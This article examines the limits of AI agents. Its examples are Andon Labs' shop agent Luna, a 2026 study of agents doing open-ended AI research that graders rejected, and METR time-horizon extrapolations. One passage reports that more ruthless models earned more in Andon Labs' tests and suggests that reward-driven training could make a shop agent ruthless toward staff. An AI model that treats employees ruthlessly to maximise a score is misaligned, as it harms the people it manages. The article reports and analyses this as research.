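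The mistakes are more informative than the losses. Luna wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and let an employee arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up its rules, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, sees this as a persistent weakness of AI agents, which often fail to act unless prompted. Forgetting a policy, or buying eggs with no way to cook them, has little to do with a shortage of practice shops. Better memory and more common sense might prevent both mistakes, and developers can work on those without waiting for a shop to succeed or fail.

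The other founder, Axel Backlund, says in RetailOwner's *When an AI agent opens a new store* that Luna can do each task individually but may also lack "a strategic element". If he is right, this is closer to what the critics predict, which is an agent that has learned every part of the job from text but still cannot combine them to run a business.

The simulation may be the wrong place to learn that element. etailment reports that in Andon Labs' tests more ruthless models made more money. Luna, by contrast, approved every request for time off, including one that left the shop unstaffed and closed. Training a model to maximise its score in Vending-Bench might make it a better shopkeeper, or it might make it so ruthless that no employee would work for it.

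### Research without a score to climb

Scientific research is a useful comparison because an AI agent can repeat a computer experiment as often as its budget allows and no rival reacts to it, but there is often no clear score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

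The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question on this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

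The agents could have run more trials. Each proposed sensible ideas, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small, weak tests, and never fundamentally changed course again. One had set aside about 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for running costs unspent. They could have dropped a failing approach and begun again, which is close to a reset, but they didn't.

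The agents also got feedback from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues note that if such a reviewer could reliably recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts as a training reward, which would make open-ended research a little more like a game. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

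Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Co-authors Kapoor and Narayanan had also argued publicly that AI progress of this kind would be slow. They have released the reviews, and the logs of the run whose subject is now public, so others can check. The result is clear enough for these agents, but newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

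The picture looks very different on tasks with a definite answer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three and a half hours. By May 2026 METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, beyond which it considers its present tasks unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) has the horizon doubling roughly every four months.

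Five years of one manager's work is about 10,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 10,000 takes a little over nine doublings, so at that pace, in about three years an AI could succeed at the appliance firm's market entry half the time. This estimate holds only if entering a market is a longer version of the tasks METR uses. Those are mostly software tasks, which a developer can restart from the same files and score automatically. When Kirgis and colleagues removed only the automatic score, agents that could do all the engineering no longer produced work that the graders would accept.
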